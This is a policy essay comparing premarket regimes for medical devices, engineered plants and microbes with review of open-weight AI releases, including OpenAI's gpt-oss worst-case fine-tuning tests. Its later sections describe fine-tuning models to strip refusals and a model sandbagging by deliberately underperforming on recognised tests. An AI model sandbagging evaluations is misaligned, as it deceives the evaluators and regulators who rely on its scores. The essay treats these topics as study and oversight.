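In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the government on health, published *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*, a review requested by the FDA. It concluded that 510(k) could not reliably screen devices for safety and effectiveness because Congress had designed it to establish equivalence to existing devices. The first predicates were devices already on sale in 1976, which the FDA had never systematically assessed, so finding a new device equivalent to one of them did not show that either was safe. The Institute stressed that it was not calling the devices on the market dangerous.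 It recommended replacing 510(k) instead of repairing it, but the FDA decided to keep the process.

Researchers have tried to measure the difference by counting recalls. *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 of devices that the FDA considered capable of causing serious harm or death. Of the recalled devices, 80 (71%) had gone through 510(k) and 21 (19%) through premarket approval. The others were mostly exempt from review.

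Those shares make 510(k) look much worse than the evidence warrants, because far more devices go through it. The FDA clears roughly 3,000 devices a year through 510(k), or 15,000 in five years, and grants premarket approval to a few dozen new ones a year. That gives about one serious recall for every 190 clearances, but one for every ten or fewer approvals. The comparison is rough, since a recalled device may have been on sale for many years. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin et al., 2021) followed individual devices over time and also found that those with premarket approval were more than twice as likely to be recalled.

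The recall counts cannot settle which route is better, or show that stricter review makes devices more dangerous. The FDA sends the riskiest products, such as pacemakers, through premarket approval, and a faulty pacemaker is more likely to prompt a serious recall than a faulty thermometer. Recalls also depend on someone noticing and reporting a problem, and many concern manufacturing errors that no review of the design would have caught. A fair test would put similar devices through both routes and compare the results.

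A comparison within 510(k) avoids some of these problems. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) found that devices cleared by comparison with a predicate that had a serious recall were about six times as likely to have one too. Some of that difference may reflect the type of product, because an unusually risky kind of implant will have both risky predicates and risky successors. Even so, the result suggests that faults can pass through the review from one device to the next.

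In 2010 DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, recalled a metal hip after about one in eight patients had needed a second operation within five years. The FDA had cleared the hip's socket without a clinical trial. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the socket's predicates back through 95 earlier devices to hips sold before 1976, some of which surgeons had stopped using because they failed too often. Each comparison in the chain may have been reasonable, but nobody had compared the last device with the first.

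### Equivalence claims for AI models

The counterpart for AI is a claim about marginal risk, that Larkspur's model is no more dangerous than one anybody can already download. Larkspur's argument is stronger for weights than for devices in one respect. A regulator can order an unsafe hip implant off the market, but a published model remains available whether or not the next one is released.

For the same reason, if an agency mistakenly lets through a dangerous model, every later developer can cite it as the predicate. The predicate may also be a model that no agency ever reviewed, just as no agency had reviewed the hip implants of 1976. Developers in other countries publish capable models without asking American regulators, and a rule based on equivalence would let those models set the American standard.

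Small differences can also add up, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned. Suppose an agency tests models on a set of cyberattack tasks and accepts a new model as equivalent if it completes at most two percentage points more of them than its predicate, because the test cannot reliably detect a smaller gap. The first public model completes 20%. If each new model uses the full allowance and becomes the next predicate, the tenth new model completes 40%, although the agency has never approved a noticeable increase. Comparing every model with the same fixed reference would prevent this, but the agency would then have to decide how much total risk to accept, which an equivalence test lets it avoid.

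The equivalence test could also miss important differences. Larkspur's model and its predicate might score the same in their published form but differ widely after someone fine-tunes both to stop refusing requests. A smaller model with the same abilities could also run on a laptop where its predicate needed a data centre, giving many more people access to those abilities. An agency could define equivalence to cover these differences, but Larkspur would then have to add the fine-tuning test it left out of its file.

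### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

The idea of an FDA for algorithms is older than today's chatbots, but it gained attention in 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability. Critics such as Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson answered that prior approval would cause technological stagnation. By May 2024, the FDA had authorised more than 800 medical devices that use AI, the great majority of them through 510(k). Those devices have a stated medical use, which makes them much easier to assess than a general-purpose model.

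*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, grew out of a workshop of experts on drugs and AI. The institute took no position on whether to create a new agency, but judged that the FDA's approach fits finished applications best. A reviewer can test a diagnostic tool against its purpose, but nobody can list in advance all the uses and harms of the general-purpose model it is built on. For such models, the institute would at least require developers to document the model and its training data.

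The institute considers approval before sale the most powerful kind of regulation, because a company that cannot sell without permission has a strong reason to cooperate. It says the FDA's influence drops significantly once a product is on the market. It also credits the FDA with producing much of what people know about medicines, since companies had to do the research to get approval. That argument applies to model weights too, because developers would have more reason to work out how to test whether safeguards withstand tampering if a release depended on the result. The institute warns that companies' fees fund FDA reviews and give the industry leverage over the agency.

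Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has written extensively about the FDA's history. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a licence that depends on required experiments, and they doubt that a simple version of it would suit the most advanced AI models. A regulator has to define the product, which is hard when other people keep modifying it, and estimate harms for which nobody has reliable probabilities. The risks may spread beyond the user, as an infection does and a drug's side effects usually do not. Many organisations also take part in building and running a single AI system. Carpenter and Ezell recommend learning from lighter forms of regulation and improving the tests first.

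Open weights make the first of those problems worse. A tablet contains the same molecule when the patient swallows it as when the FDA approved it, but a downloaded model may behave very differently after an afternoon of fine-tuning. An agency could address this by testing versions of the model altered as a capable stranger might alter them. It could also test only for a few catastrophic uses, such as help with making a pathogen, and leave aside the many ordinary harms that worried AI Now's experts. The lack of reliable probabilities is harder to avoid, because it affects any decision about release, including the decision to allow it.

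Other writers are more favourable. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) praises the FDA for its involvement from early design until after a product is on the market, rather than relying on one decision at the end. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that governments should seriously consider approval for the most advanced models, but lists several steps they should take before applying it. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* argues that companies have already broken their voluntary commitments. That supports binding rules in general, but not approval specifically, because a notify-and-object regime would also be binding.

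The FDA can approve dangerous drugs partly because doctors can decline to prescribe them and insurers can decline to pay for them. In 1998 the agency approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, on condition that the company educate patients and keep a register of them, and that sexually active women who might become pregnant take a pregnancy test at least once a month. Those conditions hold because every pack passes through a doctor and a pharmacist who can refuse to supply it. Published model weights can be downloaded without any such check, so an agency reviewing them would have to judge the release by what the most dangerous user could do with them.

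## Field releases of genetically engineered organisms: notification and permits

Releasing a genetically engineered plant outdoors is the closest physical parallel to publishing model weights, because copies can spread to people who never dealt with the maker. Unlike a chemical, the plant multiplies by itself. Its pollen can fertilise a neighbouring field, and its seed can get mixed into ordinary seed that looks the same. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has reviewed these releases since 1987, and for most of that time it has offered two routes to a field trial, a permit and a faster procedure called notification.

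USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) regulates field releases of engineered organisms under laws against plant pests, such as insects and fungi that damage crops. The rules cover an engineered organism if it contains genetic material from a plant pest, or if APHIS decides that the organism is or may be a plant pest (Congressional Research Service, *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology*, 2026). The trigger therefore depends largely on where the DNA came from. Most gene-edited products fall outside the rules because they contain no pest DNA (Grant, *USDA APHIS Compliance and Inspection Updates*, 2026). Like a size threshold for AI models, this trigger is easy to check but only loosely related to danger.

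### Permits and notification

A developer who wants a permit for a field trial must apply at least 120 days before planting. The current regulation, in APHIS's *Movement of Certain Genetically Engineered Organisms* (2025), lists 14 items for the application, including the source of the new genes, the purpose of the trial, the safeguards against escape and the method of disposal. APHIS has 30 days to check whether the application is complete. If something is missing, the 120-day period does not start until the developer supplies it. Once the application is complete, APHIS sets conditions for that particular trial.

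APHIS introduced notification in 1993 for plants that it considered familiar. A plant must meet six requirements:

1. It is not a listed noxious weed, or a weed in the area of the trial.
2. The new genetic material is stably integrated into the plant's own DNA.
3. The function of that material is known, and it does not cause plant disease.
4. It does not produce anything infectious, anything likely to poison other creatures that feed or live on the plant, or any drug or industrial compound.
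5. Any sequences from plant viruses are of kinds that pose no significant risk of creating a new virus.
6. The plant contains no sequences from animal or human viruses, and no genes whose products are likely to cause disease in animals or people.

The developer also certifies that the trial will meet six performance standards. It must ship and store the plants so that none escape, keep them from mixing with other plants, and know the identity of all the material while it is in use. No live organism used to insert the genes may remain. Neither the plants nor their offspring may persist in the environment, and after the trial the developer must either leave no seed likely to sprout or control any plants that come up. The developer chooses how to meet these standards. For instance, they set no minimum distance between the trial and the nearest ordinary crop.

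Notification is an approval procedure, despite its name. The regulation requires the developer to notify APHIS 30 days before planting and says that the agency will reply within that time. APHIS's *Notification Guidance* states explicitly that nobody may go ahead without a letter of acknowledgement, so a developer who hears nothing has to keep waiting. If APHIS turns down a notification, the developer can still apply for a permit.

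Neither a notification nor a permit allows unrestricted sale. To sell the plant without restrictions, the developer has to petition for "nonregulated status" and show that the plant is unlikely to pose a greater pest risk than the unmodified plant it came from.

| | Notification | Permit for release | Petition for nonregulated status |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it allows | Confined trial of an eligible plant | Confined trial of any regulated organism | Planting and sale free of APHIS's rules |
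| Conditions | The six standards | Set by APHIS for each trial | None |
| Time allowed for review | 30 days | 120 days | 180 days |
| Average time in fiscal year 2025 | 10 days | 45 days | One decision, within the 180 days |
| If APHIS does not reply | Developer must wait | Developer must wait | Plant stays regulated |

The average times come from APHIS's *BRS Stakeholder Meeting* (2026) and are measured from the date the agency judged an application complete. By this measure, notification saved about five weeks, much less than the legal limits suggest.

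APHIS wrote in its 2007 policy statement *Plant pests* that most engineered plants qualified for notification and were field-tested under it. Notification is now a minor route. In fiscal year 2025 APHIS acknowledged 43 notifications and issued 879 permits, counting imports and interstate shipments as well as trials. For outdoor releases alone, it acknowledged 14 notifications and issued 120 permits, so notification's share was about one in ten. That share somewhat understates notification's appeal, because the route was open for less than eight months of the year and the permits include those for microbes and insects, which cannot use it.

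### Petitions and open-weight releases

A field trial is a confined test, and all six standards rest on the assumption that the developer will recover or destroy all of the material. An open-weight release has no confined stage. Its counterpart is the petition for nonregulated status, because any farmer can grow a plant with that status anywhere without telling APHIS. The Congressional Research Service notes that once the agency finds that an organism is not a plant pest, it must grant the petition and loses its authority under the Plant Protection Act to keep regulating the organism.

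American law therefore requires a favourable decision at the step that is hardest to reverse. APHIS's test is comparative, like the FDA's 510(k) test for medical devices, but it compares each new plant with the unmodified plant it came from, so no chain of predicates can build up.

These decisions have often been slow. According to Grant, the average time to decide a petition ranged from 261 to 1,470 days between 2010 and 2024. APHIS has since cut its target from 15 months to six, partly by no longer carrying out an environmental review for each petition. In September 2026 it deregulated an American chestnut tree engineered to tolerate the blight that wiped out the species across most of its range, according to ISAAA's *USDA APHIS Deregulates Engineered American Chestnut for Blight Tolerance* (2026). Most engineered crops depend on farmers to replant them every year, but the chestnut's supporters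 want it to spread through forests by itself, so its release comes closer to being irreversible than that of any crop.

### The LibertyLink rice contamination

The best-known escape from American field trials involved LLRICE601, a rice that its developer, Aventis CropScience, had never tried to sell. The company began testing the rice, which could survive the company's weedkiller Liberty, in December 1998. According to farmdoc, a University of Illinois publisher on farm policy and law, the trials started in Puerto Rico and continued in Louisiana, Mississippi, Arkansas and Texas. They ended in 2001, about when Bayer bought the business. APHIS had granted nonregulated status to two nearly identical rice lines in 1999, but no company had marketed either.

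The trials probably ran under notification. Most trials of engineered plants did at the time, and a weedkiller-tolerance gene in a familiar crop fits the six requirements. In *Unapproved Genetically Engineered Rice Found in Food Supply*, the Center for Food Safety, a campaign group that has sued the USDA over engineered crops, refers to at least 48 "permits" for experimental rice granted since 1996 to Bayer and companies it later acquired. But campaigners often use that word for notifications too.

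In January 2006 Riceland, a farmers' cooperative in Arkansas, found traces of engineered DNA in ordinary long-grain rice. The government announced the discovery on 18 August. APHIS and the FDA concluded from the available data that the rice posed no risk to the environment or to food safety.

APHIS and the USDA's inspector general investigated for 14 months. They tested 57 rice varieties harvested between 2002 and 2006 and found LLRICE601 in one, Cheniere, and a sister line, LLRICE604, in another, CL131, according to ISAAA's *USDA Concludes GM Rice Investigation* (2007). They never determined how either line got there. According to a summary by KREI, a South Korean institute that studies farm economics, some relevant records no longer existed or were unavailable, but the investigators ruled out direct cross-pollination as the way LLRICE604 entered CL131. APHIS took no enforcement action against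 Bayer. SeedQuest reported in *APHIS Liberty Link investigation report yields few answers, says USA Rice Federation* (2007) that the federation, a trade body, complained about how little the report had resolved.

The harm was commercial. Japan stopped importing American long-grain rice, and the European Union demanded proof that shipments were free of LLRICE601. Greenpeace's *Bayer CropScience contaminates our rice* (2018) reports that after the second discovery, in CL131, farmers in Arkansas ran short of seed and many had to destroy rice they had already sown. It puts the losses of BASF, the company behind CL131's Clearfield brand, at up to $9 million. In 2011 Bayer agreed to pay up to $750 million to settle claims by American rice growers, but the regulator imposed no financial penalty on the company.

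Stricter review before the trials would almost certainly not have prevented the escape. APHIS had already approved two nearly identical lines for unrestricted planting, so it would have had no reason to refuse a small trial of a third. Confinement failed, and a permit might have helped by setting in advance the distance to other rice and the rules for handling seed. But nobody knows how the rice escaped, so it is impossible to say which condition would have stopped it.

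APHIS responded to the escape by approving the rice, extending its 1999 decision to LLRICE601 in November 2006, as FoodNavigator-USA's *USDA identifies rice in latest GM contamination* (2007) reports. The evidence on the two similar lines supported that decision, and the agency might have made it without the escape. But once an organism is in the food supply, finding it harmless is also the easiest outcome for the regulator. An agency that discovered a model's weights circulating without permission would have the same incentive to find them harmless.

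The rice was easier to trace and withdraw than a set of model weights would be. It needed a growing season to multiply, laboratories could identify it by its DNA, and most of it moved through a few seed suppliers, so the industry could withdraw two varieties and keep the other 55 on sale. The DNA also linked the rice to a single company, which made the lawsuits possible. If someone commits a crime with a modified copy of a published model, investigators may have no comparable way to identify the model, let alone a developer a court would hold responsible.

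### Tracking the trial sites

In late 2005, weeks before Riceland's discovery, the USDA's inspector general reported on how APHIS supervised field trials. According to the Center for Food Safety's summary, the auditors found that officials did not know where many of the trials were and had missed required inspections of others. Performance standards can protect neighbouring crops only if inspectors check compliance, which they cannot do without knowing where the fields are.

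The rice investigation supported that criticism. It found seven other cases in which developers had planted unapproved crops outside the permitted dates or had not harvested and destroyed them in time, according to a news report reproduced in GMWatch's *Probe into tainted rice ends*.

APHIS now publishes much better figures. In fiscal year 2025 it authorised 4,319 release sites, and developers planted at 848 distinct locations. Its staff carried out 505 inspections, nearly all in person, and found no violation in 91% of them. Only 45 of the 128 violation notices it sent that year resulted from inspections. The others came from developers' own reports and from checks of their records. The most common fault was a late or missing report, with 70 cases, including 28 that involved the report telling APHIS what a developer has planted or released. Another 24 cases involved moving or releasing organisms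 without authorisation. The agency still depends heavily on developers to tell it what they are doing, and its biotechnology staff has just shrunk by 23%, to 62 people.

### The SECURE rule and what applies in 2026

In May 2020 APHIS replaced the whole system with the SECURE rule. It exempted plants that a breeder could have produced by conventional methods, and developers could decide for themselves whether a plant qualified. Other new plants went through a short review of their pest risk. The rule also ended notification from 5 April 2021, so every trial that was still regulated needed a permit. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, objected that most engineered and gene-edited plants would escape oversight.

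Requiring permits for all field releases did not slow trials much. In fiscal year 2024, release permits took an average of 47 days, well under the 120 allowed.

On 2 December 2024 a federal court in California struck down the rule in a case brought by farming and environmental groups. Among other faults, the court found that APHIS had not dealt with conflicting scientific evidence about the exemption for plants that conventional breeding could produce, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*. The judge did not apply the ruling retroactively, because the agency had already exempted at least 99 plants. Those plants stayed exempt because revoking their exemptions would have caused legal and commercial disruption, not because the plants would have been hard to find.

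The older regulation came back into force the same day. APHIS reopened notification on 7 February 2025 and petitions on 3 March, and both were still in use in late 2026. On 9 November the agency announced a petition for an engineered corn (Bergeson, 2026, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*).

The restored system may not last long. In June 2026 APHIS sent the White House an interim rule that would exempt plants and microbes that the EPA already regulates and products that APHIS has previously reviewed and freed from regulation, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026). A month earlier, USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) asked whether the agency should keep treating engineered organisms differently from conventional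 ones. USDA wrote that decades of reviews had not revealed a materially different set of risks. That is the strongest argument for relaxing the rules, but it rests on a long record of trials that the government made developers report, and no comparable record exists for the most capable AI models.

### Engineered microbes at the EPA

The EPA reviews engineered microbes under TSCA because the law's definition of a chemical substance includes microorganisms. A 1997 rule applies the law to microbes that combine genetic material from different genera, the groups one level above species. A company must file a microbial commercial activity notice at least 90 days before starting commercial production. To test such a microbe outdoors, it can instead file a TSCA experimental release application.

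From 1997 to 2016, the EPA's silence counted as permission for a commercial notice, as it did for the ordinary premanufacture notice, while an experimental application required the agency's approval. Since June 2016, commercial production has also needed a favourable decision, so a 90-day notice is no longer enough. EPA's *TSCA Section 5 Premanufacture Review of New Chemical Substances* sets out the remaining differences between the two routes.

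| | Commercial notice | Experimental release application |
|---|---|---|
| Review period | 90 days | 60 days |
| What the EPA must find to allow it freely | The microbe is "not likely to present" an unreasonable risk | The activity "will not present" an unreasonable risk |
| If evidence is missing | The EPA must issue an order, which may still allow production | The EPA cannot make the finding, so no exemption |
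| Expected filings a year | 14 | 2 |
| Fee for a large company | $37,000 | $10,870 |

Part of the reason small experiments were treated more strictly than factories is legal. Under TSCA the notice is the normal requirement, and the experimental application is a request to be exempt from it. Congress allowed the EPA to grant such exemptions only if it found that the substance would not present an unreasonable risk, so the agency had to make a decision before a company could be exempt. In return, the company got a shorter review.

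The Toxic Substances Control Act exempts small quantities of ordinary chemicals made for research, on the reasonable assumption that a small amount can do only limited harm. That assumption fails for microbes because they reproduce. The EPA therefore extends the research exemption to microbes mainly when the work takes place inside a structure, with narrow exceptions outdoors. It applies the same reasoning to commercial production, where many microbes stay in closed tanks and produce enzymes or fuel. A company that uses certain well-understood microbes with approved containment can avoid the full notice.

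The explanation does not cover microbes that companies want to sell for use in open fields, such as bacteria that supply crops with nitrogen. Before 2016, a company could have needed approval for a trial on a few hectares, then started commercial production without approval if the EPA took no action within 90 days. The agency would at least have had the trial results by then and could have used them to justify an order, but only if its staff acted before the 90 days ended.

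By the same reasoning, containment would matter more for AI than the number of users, since a hosted model with 50 million users is still contained, like a microbe in its tank. A rule that exempted research or small-scale sharing of weights, regardless of how the recipients would protect the file, would repeat the mistake that the EPA avoided with microbes.

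## OpenAI's gpt-oss release in 2025: what a safety file for open weights can show

No American agency had to approve gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI published its weights on 5 August 2025, but the company still wrote something close to a premarket file. The file consists of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes the model and its test results, and a research paper by five of the company's staff, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025).

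### Testing the model an attacker would build

Developers had usually judged an open release by how often the model refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues thought this inadequate because it tests only the published version, as Larkspur did, so they altered gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might and tested the result. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not have trained such a model from scratch. They trained two versions to perform as well as possible, one in biology, which they also trained to stop refusing, and the other at breaking into computers.

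One biology test consists of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, on which human experts score about 20%. The published model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored higher than the experts. An agency that had seen only the zero would have learned that the published model refuses such questions, but not how well it could answer them.

| Test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss-120b |
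|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, level with rival open models |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how (multiple choice) | 80% for the experts' most common answers | Below 80%, but one point above OpenAI's hosted model o3 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts and o3 |
| Finding errors in 52 unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3, above rival open models |
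| Professional hacking puzzles | No human score | Three points below o3 |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | No human score | 0% without hints, the same as o3 |

The extra training helped much less in cybersecurity. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools. Other ways of improving its performance added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. They thought a well-funded group searching public code for flaws might manage that many attempts, but that the number would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

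OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The main exception was the test on unpublished procedures, where gpt-oss was clearly better than all three. OpenAI did not give the other models the same extra training or tools, so it probably overstated its own model's lead.

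The result also depended on when the tests were run. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found in its own tests that the altered gpt-oss scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528. Then Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that they were competitive with the altered gpt-oss. The marginal risk of publishing gpt-oss therefore fell during the review, although the model had not become any safer.

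### The decision rule

Before publishing, OpenAI asked whether the altered model reached "High" capability under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology, and concluded that it would not.

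This rule is sensible because it covers both total and marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues give marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, but, like the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they warn that small increases in risk can add up. The rule is also stricter than the one for hosted models. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology but still launched it a few weeks before gpt-oss, because it can keep safeguards in place on a hosted product.

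The weak point is that nobody outside OpenAI knows the threshold for High. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method and asked for clear criteria. According to METR (2025), OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance but would not share them.

A different threshold could have changed the result. On the know-how test, every model OpenAI tested scored below the experts' combined 80% but above the 63% that represents a strong individual expert. On the published procedures, the model card describes 54% as the expert consensus score and gives 42% for the median expert, while the paper describes the same 54% as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. METR notes that o3 had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests and failed only the one on published procedures. One reviewer advised OpenAI to drop that test from its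 criteria because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it and added the test on unpublished procedures, which o3 also failed.

### What the reviewers were allowed to review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to criticise its method. They made 22 recommendations, and the company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked as urgent. For example, it added training data on faulty laboratory procedures, replaced an outdated virology test and reported failures caused by refusals separately. METR made six of the urgent recommendations and judged that OpenAI had carried out five fully and one partly.

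The review was narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days. METR assessed the method but was not asked whether OpenAI should publish the weights, or about a richer actor, such as a biotechnology company that retrains the model extensively for legitimate reasons and publishes the new weights for others to build on. The early draft METR received contained results for a different model, o4-mini.

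METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says its conclusions did not change, but it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper because OpenAI considered the draft confidential. A regulator would need to see such drafts. The FDA chemist could find the translation errors in the thalidomide file only because she had the original German reports.

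OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company asked outsiders to check its method, rather than repeat its experiments, because few organisations outside the major AI companies could run experiments that large. That was a fair reason in 2025, but it is also a reason for a government to build the capacity to repeat them. Without that capacity, an agency would have to take the most important results in the file on trust.

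### What the file leaves out

Even an honest safety file records only what testers could get a model to do with the tools they had at the time. OpenAI used fairly simple tools and says in its model card that the hacking scores are probably lower bounds. Someone may later write software that gets much more from the same weights, or find a use that nobody tested. In October 2026, *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and had turned them into working attacks on six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

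Combining a model with other software raises the same problem. Most of the improvement in the altered biology model came from removing its refusals and letting it search the web, so anyone testing the weights without a search tool would have underestimated the model. Wallace and colleagues gave the hacking version a terminal with common security-testing tools. They did not pair gpt-oss with other language models, which they say could have raised its scores. An attacker could also split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts and give some of them to a stronger hosted model. OpenAI accounted for this only roughly, by comparing gpt-oss with a version of o3 that does not refuse.

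A model may also recognise a test and do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI has let some outside testers of its hosted models read the models' reasoning to look for signs of this. OpenAI says it did not train gpt-oss to make its reasoning look acceptable, which should make that reasoning more informative. Training a model hard to score well on dangerous tasks probably also makes sandbagging less likely. Neither method proves that a low score is genuine, and if a model often mentions being tested, a regulator would have to be more suspicious of its low scores than its high ones.

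OpenAI also did not build a worst-case version for AI self-improvement, the third risk that its framework tracks, because it considered the model far from High capability in that area. That was reasonable for gpt-oss, but a regulator should not let later developers do the same.

### Safeguards meant to survive release

A developer could leave the dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In the best-known test of this idea, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data and trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biothreat-related text, more than ten times what models protected by safety training added after the main training had withstood. The filtering did not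 visibly harm unrelated abilities.

The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in a prompt, as a search tool would. This limits the value of filtering against an attacker like the one OpenAI imagined, whose model can search the web. The models were also small, about a seventeenth the size of gpt-oss-120b. A larger model may be able to work out more of the missing information from the general science it has learned.

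OpenAI's results with filtering were less encouraging. It filtered harmful material from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about equally well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in the same way. This does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can learn a subject from half of the texts about it. Filtering can mean very different things, so a notice should have to state what the developer removed and what difference it made.

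Other researchers have tried to train models so that fine-tuning cannot easily restore harmful abilities. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues warned in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that such safeguards are very hard to test and can easily look more durable than they are. An agency could therefore accept data filtering as a reason to expect a lower score on the worst-case test, but not as a replacement for the test.

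### Evidence on the open models of 2026

OpenAI tested a model that fits on a single high-end graphics processor, but the leading open models are now much larger. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion weights, about 26 times as many as gpt-oss-120b. A worst-case test of it would therefore cost the developer far more, and a real attempt would also cost an attacker far more.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and set 4 November as the date for publishing its weights (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). The testing company Artificial Analysis had already scored the model's general ability by then. Those 12 days show that a developer can let outsiders test a finished model before it becomes impossible to withdraw. Ordinary scores are also quick to produce. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, and the AI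 researcher Sebastian Raschka had ranked it within two days.

Evidence about dangerous abilities takes longer and often comes from governments. The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. In November 2025 CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. In April 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

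Z.AI published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared 22 days later and called it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI found it similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, a hosted OpenAI model from December 2025, and in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. It described the model's safeguards and security as mixed. The safety non-profit SaferAI was harsher, finding that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The published version of such a model is already close to the worst case for refusals.

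Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. American and British government testers had it carry out a simulated attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. According to TechInformed, the testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone directed it and gave it initial access. OpenAI used different simulated networks in its 2025 tests, so the scores are not comparable. Still, no version of gpt-oss completed any of OpenAI's five scenarios unaided, and a year later an open model could do damage in a similar setting.

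CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 came too late to affect the release, because anyone could already download the model. But it shows that a government laboratory can assess a new model in about three weeks, well within a 90-day review. It also gives an agency measurements to compare against when the next developer claims its model adds no risk.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models matters for marginal risk because it shows how soon people will be able to download abilities they can now use only through a host, and how much an open release from a leading company could add.

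| Who measured it | What they compared | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
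| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights, and the lag grows by one day each day until a better open model appears. The method excludes unreleased models, so the lag behind the leading laboratories' best models is larger.

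The figures also depend on the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private figure is probably more accurate for new tasks. The trend in cyber ability is clearer, because AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used the British institute's own evaluations throughout. It found that the gap had narrowed from the six to ten months seen in most of 2025.

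Amazon's Ergo shows how a marginal-risk claim would work. When Amazon published it, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on general ability, had been available to download for 27 days, so Ergo added nothing on that measure. An agency would still have to check dangerous abilities separately and ask whether Ergo, the smaller model, is easier to run or retrain. Anthropic could not make the same argument if it published the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, which led Raschka's ranking on 3 December, because no open model came close to it.

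The gap of three to eight months between hosted and open models also weakens the case for relying on marginal risk alone. By mid-2026 the best open model matched hosted models from December 2025. Those models were five months newer than ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI had treated as High in biology. Open models have therefore probably reached that level too, although general scores are only indirect evidence about biology. A developer could now publish a model that OpenAI's first question would have ruled out in 2025, while truthfully answering no to the second.

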